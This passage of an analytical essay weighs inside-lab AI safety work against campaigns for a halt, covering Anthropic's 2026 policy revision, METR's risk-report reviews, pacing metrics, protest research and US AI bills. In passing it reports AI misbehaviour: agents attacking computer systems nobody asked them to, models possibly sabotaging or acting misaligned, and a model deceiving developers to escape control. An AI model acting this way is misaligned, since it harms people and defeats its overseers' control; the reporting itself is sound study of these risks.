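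This is first-hand testimony that the argument came up and made their work harder. They don't name an official who would have backed a moratorium if no such policy had existed, and they had an interest in explaining why their lobbying went slowly. But the mechanism is plausible, since a politician who hears some experts demand a stop and others offer a workable compromise will usually take the compromise.

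Leahy and Gabe also accused many people at the labs of privately thinking that a saner world would stop, and of keeping quiet to protect their influence. One commenter on their post noted that Amodei had implied in a podcast a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, but had given no such figure in his Senate testimony. Other commenters objected that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. One of them doubted that most lab staff held the view attributed to them, and worried that the campaigners would come to treat every real disagreement as secret dishonesty.

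Later events make the charge of silence hard to sustain in its original form. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to slow the whole frontier. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann were among the 1,171 people who signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

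However, the letter's signatories ask only for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. The employees who signed had their employers' approval, so the letter is weak evidence of what they would say without that approval. In his September essay, Amodei went further and said that the companies must slow the pace of improvement. The essay also helps to explain why he did not say so earlier. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his case, at least, campaigners may have mistaken disagreement for tactical silence.

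His essay does not endorse a halt either. It says pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, and it promises that a coordinated slowdown would preserve companies' commercial advantage and the American lead. A campaigner could reasonably see this as a new form of the old compromise. Still, in 2023 the head of Anthropic called a moratorium extreme, and three years later he asked governments to help slow his own industry.

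He may also have been responding to people who gave up on working for safety from inside AI companies. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the essay appeared days after an employee quit over safety concerns. Amodei gives two other reasons: AI's growing role in building its successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

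### What the company has offered in return

Supporters of the inside-lab strategy say that it gives researchers access to frontier models, produces practices that others copy, and puts people in a position to give credible warnings. The first benefit is real, though it mostly helps alignment research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe, and found the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic published it alongside an outside review by METR. This work required a lab's cooperation. Such research can also help bring about a halt, because officials are more likely to act on bad behaviour in a real model than on a thought experiment. But as Alexander pointed out in 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI already had safety teams with access to their latest models,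 so Anthropic added to this research rather than making it possible.

There is stronger evidence that other developers copy Anthropic's safety practices. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, noted in a call for research proposals that 16 AI companies had signed up to frontier safety commitments by the time of the 2024 Seoul summit. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' published frameworks name in advance the abilities that would make a model intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards, which is close to Anthropic's original idea. California then passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in the law at a politically dangerous time and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

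The order of events fits his account, but Anthropic was not the only source of the policy. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had put forward its own version in 2023, and governments were already looking for something to require of companies. A draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state law, which also counts against the idea that the company always pushes for stricter rules.

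These frameworks were relevant to anyone who wants a halt because they included a limited commitment to stop. Open Philanthropy remarked that such commitments suit people with a range of beliefs about AI progress, because companies need to act only once a model crosses a threshold. People who expected models to reach the thresholds soon could support the commitments as a brake, while those who expected models never to reach them lost nothing by agreeing. This works only if the commitment to stop is still in place when a model reaches the threshold.

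### The policy revision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced the third version of its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training or withhold a model if its safeguards were not ready. According to Calvin's summary, the new version drops unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risk. It puts more weight on disclosure and outside scrutiny. It recommends that major developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that Anthropic's own reviewers have no financial interest in the company.

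Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, led the revision. In a post about it, quoted by Transformer, he argued for approaches that help companies do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Much of the argument's force comes from competition. If one careful lab stops while its rivals continue, the world faces nearly as much danger and has one fewer careful lab. A company that expects this will also be tempted to decide that its model has not quite crossed the threshold. Safeguards that barely slow a company down avoid this temptation, and rivals can adopt them without falling behind.

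Critics see motivated reasoning in this, because the people who concluded that safety need not slow Anthropic down hold shares that would lose value if it did. Their financial stake is a fair reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not refute the argument. Calvin adds that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its scaling policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. If AI systems are starting to build their successors, much of the danger arises before release. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

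Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless accountability mechanisms cover the whole industry. Karnofsky could agree, but the two would disagree about what to do until such mechanisms exist. A stronger objection to the revision than self-interest is that Anthropic could have replaced its promise to stop alone with a promise to stop if named rivals did. The argument about unilateral sacrifice would not have applied to that promise. Measures chosen because they don't slow a company down also cannot gain time. Seven months later Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was not enough without also pacing the growth of capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with relying on such measures.

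Since the revision, campaigners for a halt can no longer point to a leading lab that has promised to stop if it can't show that its models are safe, which weakens their case in one respect. But the revision also strengthened the case for legally binding limits. The company that invented the voluntary commitment to stop has dropped it and blamed competition, so legislators have less reason to believe that such commitments will hold.

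### METR's reviews of the risk reports

The new policy relies on Anthropic's periodic risk reports, so its effectiveness depends largely on whether outsiders can test them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In the August edition, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic also disclosed a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

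On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best-known verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

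That reason for reassurance gets weaker with each new model. It also fits poorly with METR's finding two weeks later that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

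Anthropic's defenders can point out that all this is public because the company gave METR access. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, and it did neither. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. According to a Japanese news report (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026), six METR staff received this access from 15 October, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

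*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw its cooperation at any time. Banks can't dismiss their regulators, which weakens Amodei's comparison of the arrangement to bank supervision. METR's published reviews are some evidence that these social ties haven't made it uncritical, since it has repeatedly told Anthropic that its arguments fall short. The lack of authority is harder to answer, because METR can report that a threshold has probably been crossed but can't make anyone stop.

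A halt would need inspectors who know how to find out what happens inside a lab, and METR's staff are learning that now. Their experience may be the inside-lab strategy's most useful contribution to the people who want to shut the labs down, provided that a government eventually takes over inspections.

### Kaplan's post and the search for a speed limit

Any agreement to slow down also needs a way to measure how fast a company is developing AI. Days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company explained its methods so that other labs could use them, and identified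 computing power as one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, followed in November with a different measure, pretraining loss. This is a score for how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed that developers agree not to go below set levels of loss until they reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. He admitted that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In his post, he linked to Amodei's essay when discussing shared safety measures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post at length.

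Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and wrote that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. He also argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and reward.

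*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining loss would therefore encourage labs to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Labs could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then make a sudden jump in capabilities once the cap was lifted.

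People who badly want a limit raise similar objections, though these objections would also be convenient for a company that did not want one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, treats slowing down as urgent and says a simple cap on loss would be good, though worse than other proposals. It warns that labs could game the cap, since a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's caution looks like ordinary technical judgement, and he has given negotiators data they lacked.

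This exchange is the best evidence so far for a race to the top. Amodei called for pacing, OpenAI's chief scientist responded by publishing sensitive data, and Anthropic then did the same. The influence ran both ways, since OpenAI published the loss figures first and, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, shared more than Anthropic did. No company has yet slowed down as a result. A shared measure makes a slowdown easier to negotiate and check, but companies can publish their speeds for years without slowing down.

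### How fast the frontier would have moved anyway

The race objection depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, which no one can know. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and either sped it up or slowed it down. Its investors might have funded a less careful start-up. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, is sure that the company would have raised an equivalent sum without him, perhaps at a better valuation. He has an obvious reason to want this to be true, but other founders who left OpenAI did raise ordinary venture capital.

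*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Anthropic was also speeding up in that period. The two companies may have been spurring each other on, or both may have benefited from AI that can do AI research. Internal records of why OpenAI or Google brought a launch forward would help to separate these explanations, but no outsider has them.

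The evidence shows the direction of some of the effects but not the size of any. How much that matters depends on how likely a halt was to begin with. If a careful lab has a 0.3 chance of averting catastrophe and a halt has a 0.05 chance, then even a lab that ended all hope of a halt would raise the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.3. If the two figures were reversed, even slight interference with a halt could make the lab do more harm than good. Both conclusions assume that a lab that fails leaves the world no worse off. Most campaigners for a halt reject that assumption because they fear that the careful lab will itself build a system nobody can control.

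## The pause letter, the superintelligence statement and the effect of radicals on moderates

Campaigners for a halt also affect the labs and everyone else who works on AI safety. Their demands may make cautious reformers look more sensible, or may make anyone who worries about AI look like a crank. Social scientists have tested both possibilities on climate and animal rights protests. The record of campaigns against advanced AI is shorter and, for most purposes, begins with an open letter in 2023.

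### The letter of March 2023 and the events that followed

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The organisers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The organisers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. They said they did not want to stop AI development in general.

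The letter collected 31,810 signatures. The Future of Life Institute advertised it with the names of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Elon Musk also signed, and less than four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI, which made it easy to dismiss the letter as an attempt by lagging competitors to hold OpenAI back.

The organisers had tried to make refusal awkward by quoting OpenAI's recent statement that leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power. "We agree. That point is now," they wrote. No leading lab paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, but also said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Some moderate safety advocates were also unenthusiastic, including a few of the experts FAR AI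 interviewed and, in hindsight, Amodei. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July seven AI companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In November the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and launched what is now the UK AI Security Institute.

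The letter came before all of this, but ChatGPT had put AI on front pages months before the letter, and European officials had been working on their AI Act since 2021. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* treats the executive order and the British institute as successes of the "inside game", in this case work within government. The order's contents are slightly better evidence of the letter's influence than its timing. Biden made developers report their largest training runs and computing clusters, much as the letter's signatories had asked governments to track computing power. But specialists had been recommending that too, and officials could have taken the idea from them. The pause itself, the letter's most distinctive request, never happened, and President Trump later rescinded the order.

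The lab heads signed the one-sentence statement in May, two months after declining to pause. This fits the idea that a radical demand makes a milder one acceptable, but it fits equally well with the idea that a company loses nothing by signing a statement that imposes no obligations.

### From a six-month pause to an open-ended ban

In October 2025, the same month Tegmark divided the safety community into two camps, his Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is much more demanding than the 2023 letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute counts 134,015 signatories, about four times as many as the letter had. They range from the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, President Trump's former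 chief strategist.

The superintelligence statement corrects a weakness in the pause letter, whose six-month pause could run out before anyone had learned to control the systems. The statement's ban would last until its two conditions were met. But it doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how inspectors would recognise a forbidden project. Legislators faced such questions when they drafted the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in 2026.

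Signatures are weak evidence of political strength because signing takes only a minute. Marches are stronger evidence because they take an afternoon, and attendance has grown from a very low base. PauseAI (2026), a campaign group that wants binding international rules, counted more than 300 people at a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February. It called this the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). On 5 December hundreds more marched through central London with Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for blocking roads.

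The movement is growing partly by taking in people with other complaints. The February marchers' concerns included jobs, art and democracy. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* calls the marchers a coalition, and quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling them that they "do not agree on everything". In the United States, the group Irreplaceable organised a walkout on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covers a rally that day outside OpenAI's headquarters. The 18 partners listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Schools Drop ICE.

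Such allies make the movement larger, but most of them are on the American left. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, told Transformer that climate change had become a partisan issue and that AI campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs". Bannon signed the 2025 statement, which suggests that they still have time to avoid it.

Most of these campaigners obey the law. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, and the most dramatic protests of 2025 were hunger strikes, including one by Michael Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's London offices. The worst scare came that November, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, which opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI issued statements condemning violence.

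### Contrast or guilt by association

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the effect of a movement's radicals on support for its moderates. Herbert Haines introduced the idea in 1984 in a study of the American civil rights movement. He argued that the rise of more radical Black organisations led white donors to give more to moderate ones, although many people had expected a backlash.

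Radicals can help or hurt moderates. A person with a petition seems reasonable next to someone who throws stones, and people who think of themselves as reasonable may identify with the petitioner. Psychologists call this contrast. But an audience may also fail to distinguish between the two and blame the petitioner for the stone-throwing, which is called assimilation, or guilt by association.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested which tendency is stronger. In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's aims and methods independently. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals for food. It either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over delivery trucks and in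 some cases advocated violence. The second group, a moderate one that held peaceful demonstrations, was the same for everyone.

Their second experiment put 1,656 people through the same procedure with climate groups. Here the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels over 15 years or end their use within one, and its members either marched or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group came out as follows:

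| Aims and methods of the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful methods | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical methods | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, peaceful methods | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical methods | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Overall, radical methods raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both gains are small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation. Participants also rated the moderate group's methods as less radical when the other group's methods were extreme, as one would expect from contrast. Radical aims had no statistically reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

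In the animal rights experiment, radical methods reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Radical aims reduced the radical group's support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, and did not measurably increase support for the moderates.

Simpson and colleagues note that their design favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. If people hear about the moderates weeks after hearing about the radicals, or the reverse, they may remember only that the movement contains fanatics. Contrast should also be stronger if the moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals. It should weaken, and might turn into guilt by association, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are the same.

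*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a larger experiment, which measured the reactions of a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests did not raise support for a more moderate group. They lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests caused larger falls.

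Simpson and colleagues found no such damage to the wider cause, and neither did two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). In those two studies, disruption turned people against the activists but not against the climate movement or climate action. By contrast, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics at animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests reduced support for the protesters' causes. Across these experiments, radicals fairly consistently made themselves unpopular, but the effect on the rest of their movement varied.

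### Evidence from real protests

In November 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent five days climbing gantries over the M25 motorway around London to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew the dates in advance and commissioned the pollster YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample before and after the protests. Of the 1,741 people who answered the first survey, 1,415 answered the second. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

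The researchers found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also warmed to Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Each extra point of awareness went with an extra 0.14 points of identification with Friends of the Earth (p = 0.004) and 0.09 points of support for it (p = 0.007). The share of people who said they supported the group rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

Not all of that rise can be a flank effect. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil went up by only 0.21 points, because most people had already heard of it. Multiplying that by 0.09 gives an increase in support of about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06 recorded in the surveys. The COP27 climate summit also took place during those weeks, and people who follow the news closely would have heard more about both it and the blockades. Social Change Lab replies that general attention to the climate can't be the whole explanation,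 because awareness of Just Stop Oil was correlated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policy.

In that reply, support for climate policy, which both groups ultimately want, tended to fall slightly as awareness of Just Stop Oil rose, though the result could easily be chance (p = 0.19). There were also weak signs of polarisation, with support for climate policy falling among sceptics and rising among sympathisers.

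German news coverage shows a similar split. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments about Last Generation, which blocked roads, and the more moderate Fridays for Future. In the 30 days after heavier coverage of Last Generation, articles and comments in left-leaning outlets became more favourable to Fridays for Future, while comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Over longer periods, the researchers found no robust effect except a negative one in comments on left-leaning outlets.

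### Whether the results carry over to AI

No published survey experiment seems to have tested the radical flank effect for AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people how far they supported campaigns and laws to slow AI down, or a ban on AI smarter than humans, but did not test how radical groups affect that support. A proper test would randomly assign people to read about a blockade of a lab, a lawful march or neither, and then ask what they thought of Anthropic, of a group that wants mandatory safety testing, and of a law requiring such tests.

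Those three answers might well move in different directions, and this is the biggest problem with applying climate research to AI safety. In the studies so far, moderates such as Friends of the Earth wanted a gentler version of what the radicals wanted, so helping the moderates plausibly helped the cause. But some moderates in AI safety work for the companies that the radicals want to stop. If a blockade makes Anthropic look like the sensible party, the public may grow more comfortable with a company that is still training more powerful models. That would help the inside-lab strategy and hinder halt advocacy, yet a survey that measured only support for moderates would record it as a success.

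The public might also not see the radicals and moderates as one movement. Simpson and colleagues think the effect depends on which groups people place in the same category. A voter who sees protesters and a technology company has little reason to judge one against the other. Social Change Lab suggests that the effect works best in large movements where people can easily tell the factions apart, and over 90% of its respondents had heard of Just Stop Oil. PauseAI, with a record turnout of around 1,000, is probably far less well known.

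PauseAI also combines demanding aims with peaceful methods, a mix that helped moderates least in the experiments. If those results carry over, its marches do little for the reputation of more moderate groups, though they may help in other ways, such as recruiting supporters and getting politicians' attention. The public may not consider its aims radical. De Simone says a pause is broadly popular with Americans. If he is right, campaigners for a halt are closer to the average voter than the labs are, and calling them the radical flank reflects how people inside the AI safety community see them.

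### Arguments between campaigners and lab staff

Campaigners get some of their best material from the labs, because a lab researcher's estimate of the risk carries much more weight than a protester's. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that protesters gathered outside Downing Street in September after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The organisers of the October walkout displayed a quotation with the same figure on their website.

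But a listener may also discount the warning, reasoning that nobody who believed such a figure would keep working there. Lab staff usually reply that somebody will build these systems anyway, an argument that is coherent but hard to convey in a slogan.

Outside pressure can also help people inside a company argue for safety. A company is more likely to accept a safety measure if refusing would bring worse publicity or a harsher law. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand home insulation. Its tactics were unpopular and it admitted that it had not achieved its goals, but moderate groups working on insulation then made progress and won policy changes. A safety researcher who wanted to delay a model could similarly argue that a delay would harm the company less than becoming the next target. This is plausible, but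 no lab is publicly known to have delayed a model because of a protest. Pressure also works best on companies that mind being shamed, as Alexander objected in 2022.

The argument that campaigners do harm rests mostly on guilt by association. The writer Anton Leicht warns that a popular movement exposes reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". He also expects a broad coalition to take up crude or unworkable proposals, which would muddle the policy debate. Some of the conditions for guilt by association exist, since most people know little about the groups involved and opponents have money to spend on linking them. Leading the Future, a network of political campaign funds whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

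Campaigners can reply that they already forbid law-breaking and condemn threats, and that a well-funded opponent will call even modest rules extreme whether or not anyone marches. The research supports them on reputation, since neither the French experiment nor the Just Stop Oil survey found that radicals damaged the moderates' standing. But the French participants turned against the carbon tax as well as the people who had damaged infrastructure, so sabotage is a greater threat to those who want AI laws than embarrassing allies are. A violent attack on a lab would be far more extreme than anything in these studies, and Rogers thinks violence can bring down a whole movement.

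Halt advocates in turn criticize lab staff. De Simone told Transformer that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" even though all of them are in the same race. He says climate activists learned decades ago not to trust the industry or let it set the narrative. Other critics use the term "safetywashing" for the respectability that safety researchers lend a company while it builds ever more powerful models.

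Lab staff can fairly reply that some officials will never listen to a protester. When Amodei asked governments in September 2026 to help slow the industry down, nobody could dismiss him as ignorant of the technology or hostile to it. Campaigners can fairly respond that they had been asking for a slowdown for three years by then, and that without them he might have had no audience willing to take the idea seriously. Both accounts fit the order of events, and both could be true.

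## Partial regulation or a ban: the AI bills before Congress in 2026

In 2026, members of Congress drafted AI bills ranging from disclosure rules for AI companies to a ban on superintelligence. Moderate safety groups, campaigners for a halt and the labs wanted different things from the bills. The session therefore gives some evidence on whether these groups strengthened or weakened one another's bargaining positions, although none of the main bills had become law by early December. Safety groups disagreed most sharply about how much state law to give up in exchange for federal safety rules, a question that had little to do with a ban.

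### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

In early June Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made the largest AI developers publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes, report safety incidents, and pay independent verifiers to judge whether their precautions were good enough. CAISI, the federal body that tests advanced models, would have licensed the verifiers. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, and state attorneys general would have helped enforce the rules.

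In return, Obernolte wanted preemption, meaning that the federal law would override state laws on the same subject. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still have enforced rules on how companies deploy AI, as well as general laws on matters such as civil rights and product liability. In 2025, Obernolte had supported a much broader moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

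*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) made a strong case for the safety half of the bargain. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought that only the federal government had the staff and legal authority to run a serious auditing system. An Illinois law will require audits once it takes effect, but the AI companies will choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will have a reason to compete by being lenient. CAISI could have written rules on conflicts of interest and revoked the licences of auditors who broke them. California already requires published safety plans, but Elon Musk's xAI complies with a cursory one. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard for these plans.

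Even so, Bullock judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to consider what a state law does, not only its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could obey it only by training their models differently. He worried most about laws that states had not yet written. He expected that as AI became more dangerous, legislatures would pass rules between 2027 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026, and the draft would have blocked many of them.

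### Why most safety groups refused

Opponents organised before anyone had seen the text. In a letter of 21 May published by Tech Oversight (2026), a coalition that had spent a year fighting preemption urged Trahan to reject any such deal. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a leading safety advocacy group, then bought advertisements in her district. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes a six-figure campaign of two spots. One used footage of civil rights marches to warn that "AI oligarchs" wanted to undo those rights and that Trahan was siding with them. The other set alarming headlines to "Amazing Grace".

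ARI's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* lists the groups that gathered thousands of petitions with ARI, including Encode, which works on AI safety, and broader organisations such as Public Citizen. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports criticism that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected, according to ARI's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, as did House Democrats' commission on AI.

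Some of these critics liked the safety rules. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) acknowledged that parts of the draft were worth doing, but argued that Congress could pass them at any time without affecting state law.

Leicht thinks the groups paid too little attention to what they were turning down. He attributes their refusal to two decisions. They decided to wait, because they expected public concern and new state laws to bring better offers. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium, which included child safety groups, labour unions and populists of both parties. Most of those allies would never have given up state laws in exchange for narrow rules about catastrophic risk. Leicht considers both decisions reasonable but damaging. He suspects that the attacks deterred potential sponsors and led other politicians to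 expect hostile advertisements if they made an unorthodox safety proposal.

He also concedes that the draft would probably never have passed, which limits the direct harm of rejecting it. Suppose support from every safety group would have given it a one-in-ten chance of becoming law. Holding out for a law twice as valuable makes sense if that law has more than a one-in-twenty chance, or somewhat more if delay is dangerous. But if the draft would do net harm, as Bullock believes, it is worth refusing even if nobody ever offers a better one.

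### What the next six months brought

Seven weeks later, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contained the draft's provisions on the most advanced models. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats sponsored it. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the act would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

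The safety rules had also improved. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had noted that the June draft, unlike state laws, did not count a model deceiving its developers to escape their controls as a critical safety incident. The new bill did count it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Several critics of the June draft responded more favorably to the new bill. In *What They're Saying*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Bullock calls it by far the best bill on AI safety introduced anywhere, and Encode's Nathan Calvin calls it meaningfully better than the draft. Leicht thought it "actually worth going for". ARI's president, Brad Carson, was less satisfied. He objects in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would begin at once, although the new verifiers would take years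 to set up. The new bill's preemption was also permanent, though narrower than the draft's, which would have expired after three years.

Trahan's office said that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption in response to feedback, which is direct evidence that the critics improved the offer. The statement does not show whether the advertisements or the detailed legal criticism persuaded the sponsors. The two may have worked together, since ARI made the first version politically risky to support and Bullock explained which version he and others could accept.

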